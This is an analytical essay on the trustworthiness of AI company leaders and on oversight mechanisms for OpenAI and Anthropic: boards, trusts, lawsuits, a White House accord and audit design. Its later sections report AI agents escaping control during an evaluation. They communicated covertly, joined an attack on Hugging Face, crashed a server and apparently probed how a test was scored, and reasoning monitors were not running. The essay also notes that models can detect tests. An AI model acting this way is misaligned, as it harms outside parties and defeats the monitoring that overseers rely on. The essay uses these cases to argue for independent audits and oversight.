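*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic led by three months, it would lose half its lead in a six-week delay. That would be a real sacrifice, and on its face it answers Sacks.

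But only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training. Companies also postpone training for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished code, and a leader could describe such a delay as caution. The embedded evaluators could settle this by reading the planning documents written before the decision to delay and publishing the original start date. Until they do, the delay is decent evidence of sincerity, but it relies on the leader's own account.

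### Can a leader warn about a race and still run in it?

In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh wrote that a warning must at some point lead a company to act differently. Amodei's main defence is that others, including authoritarian states, would build the technology anyway, so a careful company does more good by taking part. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

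Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

Either of them could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and its good example cuts this to 16%. If competition from Anthropic also makes everyone hurry, that might raise the risk by half, to 24%. Amodei could sincerely believe in the first effect and be wrong about the size of the second.

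According to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped start the American atomic bomb project because he feared Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. The comparison suggests that Amodei is sincere, but it should also make him nervous, because Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb.

The claim that others would race anyway became less convincing on 12 September, because the leaders of four of the main competitors had said they would rather go slower. The leaders of Meta and the Chinese companies had not said this. In September, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and in November he said that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his own figures,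 he probably can't get that much time unless China slows down too.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) makes a similar criticism on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group. He and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", and their disagreement with him doesn't depend on doubting his honesty.

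### Leaving the companies

Employees who share these worries must choose between leaving and trying to change their company from inside. Umoh calls these options "exit" and "voice", terms borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman. Coxon left, probably giving up millions of dollars in equity, according to Alexander. That makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing, but it could still be wrong, and Marcus calls his claims "tall tales".

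On 8 October Bengio urged others to follow, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Respected safety researchers make a company look responsible even when its managers overrule them, and those whose objections never change anything may do more good outside. But outside evaluators need people inside who will answer their questions, and the new protection in California's SB 53 mainly covers employees who work on catastrophic risks. If everyone who worries about safety resigned, fewer people would be left to notice and report problems.

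### What Amodei thinks about handing decisions to AI

In November, an argument broke out over what Amodei and his staff privately believe. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources, unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, described a consensus among "some employees", a phrase that leaves the number unclear.

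Mills also quoted Amodei telling the *New York Times* in February that when lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. She cited a 2024 essay in which he imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think humans should be rewarded for. She also included his statement that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

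Amodei answered the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Axios spokesperson replied that the outlet stood by its report, which "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

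Amodei and Axios were partly arguing about different claims. Amodei denied the headline's claim about surrendering free will, but the article's main claim was about surrendering *some* decisions, which he has openly supported. His distinction explains the remark about life-critical cases fairly well, since a self-driving car makes life-or-death decisions without governing anyone. It fits the 2024 essay less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of government, though he offered that only as one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. He could have ended much of the dispute by addressing each one.

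There is little evidence here that Amodei says one thing in private and another in public, because the most striking quotations all came from published interviews and essays. The claim about his staff is harder to check. An anonymous survey asking Anthropic employees which decisions they would hand over, and under what conditions, would be more informative than additional unnamed sources.

Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, had both spoken in favor of human control. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human agency without doing anything different in their products. The challenge is reasonable, and the rivals could answer it by naming decisions that their products always leave to a person and Claude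 does not.

### Jensen Huang and smuggled chips

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most frontier AI companies use to train their models. American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). PBS News' *Fact-checking Jensen Huang's Senate testimony against his past comments* (2026) found that several of his answers appeared to contradict his earlier statements.

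Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warned of a possible "cover-up", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren called the affair a "huge national security scandal". A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

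Nvidia may have obeyed the rules even if smugglers obtained its chips, since they can buy from intermediaries in other countries. Huang's change of position also doesn't prove that he lied in 2025. "No evidence" is a claim about what Nvidia had seen, so it was false only if the company already had credible reports. The dates of the first warnings to its compliance staff would show whether it did, and the messages passing those warnings up the company would show whether Huang knew. But a seller that doesn't look hard for smuggling can truthfully say for years that it has no evidence, and Nvidia gets paid for a chip wherever it ends up.

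Two days before the hearing, House investigators had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. According to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026), the committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or about one every two and a half minutes. The count is weaker evidence of evasion than it sounds, because the head of a company with more than 42,000 employees won't know many things, and the committees chose which phrases to count. A count of how often he said he could not recall meetings he had attended would be more useful.

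Nvidia's board had its own reason to doubt Huang. He had left his post in November after reports about his personal conduct, including reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company whose ties to Nvidia the senators also examined. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence, but Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him on 23 November, citing government input that his return posed no national security risk. That answers the government's concern, but the directors also needed to know whether he had taken part in any decision about Megaspeed. They could check Nvidia's records and publish what they find.

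### What distrust does to policy

Olson thought a swift pause was unlikely because "few really trust the industry" or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Critics objected that Anthropic's suggested evaluator, METR, had close ties to the companies. Businesses that use cheap Chinese models feared that a slowdown would lead to restrictions on those models, since few people expected China to join. Trump administration officials had long suspected regulatory capture.

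These critics are mostly investors, executives and officials, so their views don't show what the public thinks. Marcus reproduces a social media post about a *Politico* poll from mid-September, in which nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The post didn't give the sample size or the exact question. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026, in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs.

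Neither result measures trust in AI companies or their leaders. People may fear extinction because they believe Amodei's warnings, or because they don't believe he can prevent it. They may oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills. To measure trust, pollsters would have to ask about a specific company and claim, for example, whether people believe OpenAI's claim that it tested its latest model for dangerous abilities.

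Distrust of the leaders is a good reason not to let them write the rules or choose who checks them, and it also strengthens the case for outside inspection. A legislator who thinks Amodei only wants market share should want evaluators inside Anthropic even more than a legislator who believes him does.

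## Late 2025 to December 2026: Regulators and outside auditors ask for proof

The attorneys general of California and Delaware won some right to look inside OpenAI almost a year before Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies. They agreed not to oppose OpenAI's 2025 restructuring in return for written commitments from the company. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway, accusing it of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models.

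### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI originally wanted to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and she and Bonta pushed the company to drop the idea, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings had a say because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation and the state's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

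Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025. KPBS (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth $130 billion. The foundation has control regardless of the size of that stake, because it holds a special class of shares that lets its board appoint and remove the company's directors.

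On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is a stricter duty than directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Delaware secured nearly identical terms. California also gets quarterly meetings with senior executives.

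Some of these powers are weaker than they look. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is entitled to whatever the company regularly gives its directors, plus any safety information it shares with them. That right doesn't help if management withholds something from the directors, and in 2023 the directors knew mostly what the executives chose to tell them. The duty to put the mission first covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, regretted that it did not extend to lobbying. The directors can therefore still consider profits when they decide whether to oppose a safety bill.

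The Foundation could even give up its control, which lasts only while it holds the special shares. Its own board decides whether to part with them. The Foundation must notify Bonta 21 days before it consents to a change of control. He can't veto the change, but he would have that time to decide whether to go to court.

The agreement sets no penalties. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, where a judge would decide what to order. Bonta's strongest leverage is probably a condition near the end of the agreement, which makes his promise not to object depend on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If a document showed that OpenAI had hidden something important from him during the review, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. A judge might still hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors had since relied on.

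### Nine people on both boards

Both states required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in sitting on the Foundation's board but not the company's. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to this role, an AI safety researcher who once worked at the company and later advised the US government. After his appointment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, which they were supposed to supervise.

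The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that grades the company on its first year, concedes that the appointment met the requirement but says it did so "just barely". That is unfair about the timing, since the deadline was nearly seven weeks away. California's wording offers a better objection. It calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. But Delaware's version requires only that two directors stay off the company's board, and a newcomer is likely to be more independent than a longtime colleague, so it would be strange to dispute the appointment on this ground.

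The critics are right that two out of 11 is few. But the attorneys general accepted that number when they signed, so the criticism applies to them at least as much as to OpenAI.

The agreement obliges the company to supply whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably requires, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The site is wrong to say that it obliges the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly. OpenAI would break its promise only by refusing a request. If the committee has too few staff because nobody on the Foundation's board asked for more, that is a worrying failure of oversight, but the company has not broken its promise.

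The site also criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams, which the agreement does not forbid. Its objection about conflicts of interest is stronger. OpenAI promised "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but the board itself judges who is independent. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. These ties don't disqualify the three directors, but because of them OpenAI should publish which directors it counts as independent and why.

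### The safety committee's first year

The best evidence that the committee does anything is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had held up others. He recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes him, gives the committee credit for this. Outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why, but sworn testimony about specific acts is much stronger evidence than a company's statement that it takes oversight seriously.

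The Hugging Face breach was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee at either point. If nobody did, Kolter's power to stop a release was useless, because the danger came from a test, not a release, and he hadn't heard about it.

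Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had staff devoted to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. It also had no chief executive of its own, as Altman was chief executive of both when he testified in May. The committee's members are part-time directors, and it is hard to see how they could follow thousands of experiments without help.

OpenAI must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. A useful report would list each time the committee intervened and when management told the committee about each serious incident. Readers could tell from the dates alone whether the committee supervises the company or only hears about events afterwards.

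### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic approached the same problem by keeping the supervisors off its board. In 2023, it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose five trustees would have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors, and elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The trust elected Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

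Trustees who don't sit on the board have no board decisions of their own to defend, which is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement. But they also have less direct access to the facts, and choosing a director gives them little control over any particular decision. The trust could not have stopped Anthropic when it withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, though some of the company's risk reports now need the trust's approval.

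The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. This was meant as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly, but that supermajority would be easiest to gather when the trustees were costing shareholders money. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it should publish every objection the trustees make and what the board did next.

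### Which false statements the law can punish

A board or a trust can replace a leader it no longer believes. Officials can demand documents and go to court, but each law covers only some kinds of false statements. The examples in the table are invented.

| Legal route | A false statement it could reach | What someone must prove | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's unfair competition law | "We monitor every experimental model", on a company's website | The statement was likely to deceive the public | Court orders, repayment, penalties of $2,500 per violation |
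| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules on deception | A false assurance to chatbot users about safeguards | It was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An order first, then fines for breaking it |
| Securities law, documents for a public share sale | A claim that outside experts had tested a model | It was untrue and important to investors | Compensation for investors |
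| Securities law, other statements | The same claim in an interview | Also that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless | Fines, damages, sometimes a ban on running a listed company |
| The October 2025 agreement | A false answer to the attorney general during the review | It was material to the decision not to object | Whatever a judge orders |

Only one of the five routes always depends on what the speaker knew. Under most of the law, the issue is therefore whether people would have been misled, rather than whether Altman is a liar, the question that occupied Musk's lawyers for weeks.

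### California's subpoena and lawsuit

In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and on 30 September he sent OpenAI a subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) gives his reasons. He sued 47 days later, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). That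 doesn't answer the complaint about documents, although a company is entitled to dispute how much a subpoena covers. The lawsuit gives the state access to discovery, and a judge can settle such disputes.

OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it disclosed only 27 cases publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference proves deception only if OpenAI led people to think that the 27 were all of them, however bad it looks. By the end of September, OpenAI had said publicly that it was notifying more than 100 organisations, which doesn't suggest that there were only a few cases. Some of the undisclosed cases may also have been trivial. A one-line description of each would show whether OpenAI had held back the embarrassing ones.

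The state's better argument is about assurances that OpenAI gave before the breach. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain noted. That would make any earlier claim that it always monitored such tests false, even if the company believed it, but not a claim that monitoring was important. The state will have to produce OpenAI's exact words and their date.

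After the breach, OpenAI said it had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. These statements can both be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers' data. But a reader could easily have thought OpenAI meant any customer's data, and under this law what counts is a statement's likely effect on readers.

The possible penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If the court found 20 misleading statements and counted each once, the two defendants, the Foundation and the company, would pay $50,000 each. If it instead counted a violation for each of a million Californians who had read a statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It can seek those orders under a second claim, public nuisance, which doesn't require a false statement.

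Unlike Bonta, Florida sued Altman personally, on 1 June 2026, in a case about ChatGPT's effects on users. PPC Land (2026) reported that the Florida Attorney General alleges OpenAI and Altman falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, that the claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and that the state is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation in the suit as a whole. Fraud normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, so Florida's claim is harder to prove than California's. It also comes closer to testing Altman's testimony in Musk's case, three weeks before the suit, that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

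### The FTC and the stock market

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. A senior FTC official called its inquiry the first formal American enforcement action over runaway AI agents, in a Reuters report summarised by IT之家's *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026). Iowa's attorney general also led 15 states in asking OpenAI for information about the breach.

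The FTC protects consumers, so it probably couldn't act against a leader who misled only the board or a senator. But it can obtain a company's internal records without waiting for a whistleblower. Because its inquiry covers several companies, it may also find out whether OpenAI had unusually bad controls or was unusually unlucky.

Securities law goes further by requiring the chief executive of a listed American company to personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. Knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. Zuckerberg and Huang have had this duty for years, as has Musk at Tesla. It now also covers Amodei at Anthropic and Musk at SpaceX, because both companies went public in 2026. OpenAI's leaders don't yet have to certify reports this way, but the rule against defrauding investors still applies to them because it also covers private share sales.

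Securities law is a weak check on safety claims because it protects investors' money. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion says it ran four tests for biological weapons but ran only three, and the missing test would have cost $200,000. A biologist might be outraged, but a shareholder might reasonably not care, in which case the false statement may not be legally material. Executives can also say that safety is their "highest priority" with little legal risk, since courts tend to treat such phrases as too vague for investors to rely on.

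Making promises enforceable can also make them weaker. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework commits the company to work with third parties on testing, whereas under the new one the company "may solicit and obtain input". California can penalise OpenAI for departing from the new, weaker framework.

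### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day before Bonta's subpoena, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The signatories promised four things:

1. Controls on their most capable models.
2. Internal monitoring of whether those controls work.
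3. Independent audits.
4. Oversight by the board.

This list is from the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. A company that did all four things well would be much easier to trust. But the accord is voluntary and was described as "morally binding", as in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as self-regulation.

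The companies also had a large part in writing the accord. Sources told Semafor that Zuckerberg circulated the first version before the meeting, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. He was right, because "independent audits" could mean that auditors get a month of access to everything or only an afternoon presentation.

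The accord could still have some unintended legal effect. Nobody can punish a company for ignoring it, but the laws in the table may apply if a chief executive tells customers or investors that an independent auditor has approved the company's controls when none has. A reporter who asks each signatory who its auditor is and when the last audit took place would either learn something useful or get a statement that officials can check.

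### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation was an early public example of what outsiders can find. OpenAI worked with two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. In August 2026, METR published what it called a "brief independent investigation," which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

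Hugging Face thought the agents had been trying to obtain answers to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, an explanation that neither company had an obvious reason to invent. Reaching that conclusion required records of what the agents wrote and did, and questioning Altman could not have replaced them.

METR investigated what the agents did, but to establish what the managers knew, it would also have needed incident tickets, internal messages and interviews with the people who decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. Any such report should state how many days the evaluators had, which records they requested but didn't get, and whether the company could change the text. Without these details, readers have to take the findings on trust, which an outside evaluation is supposed to make unnecessary.

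METR also has ties to the people it examines. It grew out of a research group that Christiano founded, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In a field this small, almost anyone competent to read the records has worked with someone who wrote them. Excluding all such people would leave the work to generalists whom a company could easily confuse. Publishing the ties and keeping people out of decisions where they have a conflict is more practical. Christiano, for instance, should take no part in choosing METR for future work now that he sits on the Foundation's board.

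OpenAI's dismissal of the employee who had been METR's contact showed another weakness. Whatever the reason, a company that can remove the one person who answers an evaluator's questions has a lot of control over the answers.

### What an audit needs

Auditors need access to records that the company hasn't selected for them. Suppose a company has had 80 incidents and handled eight of them badly. If it chooses ten for the auditor to examine, it can leave out all eight. If the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one bad case is about 67%, and with 20 it is about 91%. This works only if the list of 80 is complete, so the auditor also has to search the raw logs for unrecorded incidents. Testing the finished model isn't enough, because capable models can increasingly detect a test and behave differently, as *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues,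 2026) points out.

An evaluator that gets a third of its income from one company will hesitate to call a statement by that company's chief executive false. Companies could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their spending on computing power, and a public body could assign the evaluators and rotate them every few years. The fund should also provide the evaluators' free computing credits, since a company can withdraw those as easily as a fee.

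The evaluator should be free to publish its report. The company should have a short, fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to request cuts, and only to protect security details, personal data or genuine trade secrets. The evaluator should decide which cuts to make and state their number and kind. The company can publish a reply but shouldn't be able to delay the report until after a release.

Evaluators need several contacts on the company's staff, some of whom they choose themselves, and the right to interview anyone there in private. A written rule should specify which documents the contacts may show them. If the company wants to dismiss a contact during an audit or within a year after it, the board's safety committee should first review the reasons, and the evaluator should be told. The company could still dismiss a contact who leaked secrets, once the committee had confirmed the leak.

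With these four things, an auditor could check a chief executive's claim, such as "we tested this model for cyberattacks before we released it", without asking the chief executive. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that after the breach, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls. It objects that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary. That is true, but it is much better for OpenAI to request a binding rule than to seek protection from one.

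### Secrecy and security

The companies' most serious objection is that giving auditors access creates one more way for thieves to steal a model's weights or a list of its unfixed weaknesses. OpenAI likewise cited the protection of sensitive information when it dismissed the three safety researchers.

Companies can manage most of this risk. Evaluators can read sensitive material in the company's offices, on its machines, with a log of everything they open. They rarely need the weights. Security clearances and limits on where evaluators can work afterward would also help, but would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Some risk will remain, but the company accepts a similar risk whenever it hires an engineer.

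Competition is a weaker reason for secrecy. A rival would want to know how a company trains its models, and an auditor who later joined the rival could reveal it. But knowing whether the company ran a safety test would not help the rival much.

Companies may avoid documenting weaknesses mainly because they fear regulators and lawsuits, though they mention this objection least in public. A company that documents a weakness shows regulators and plaintiffs where to look, while a competitor that writes nothing down avoids that risk. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that readers don't much trust voluntary disclosures because nobody has verified them, so the honest company takes on the risk and gets little credit. The researchers propose independent certification to help buyers and investors tell the two companies apart. This would help, but a certificate covering a whole system is weak evidence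 that a particular statement by its maker was true.

Requiring the same audit of every frontier company would remove the advantage of keeping quiet. Legislators could also keep AI audit reports out of lawsuits for damages, as American law does with the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on aviation accidents. This would give companies less reason to hide mistakes. The rule should not protect a company's underlying records or anyone who lies to the auditor.
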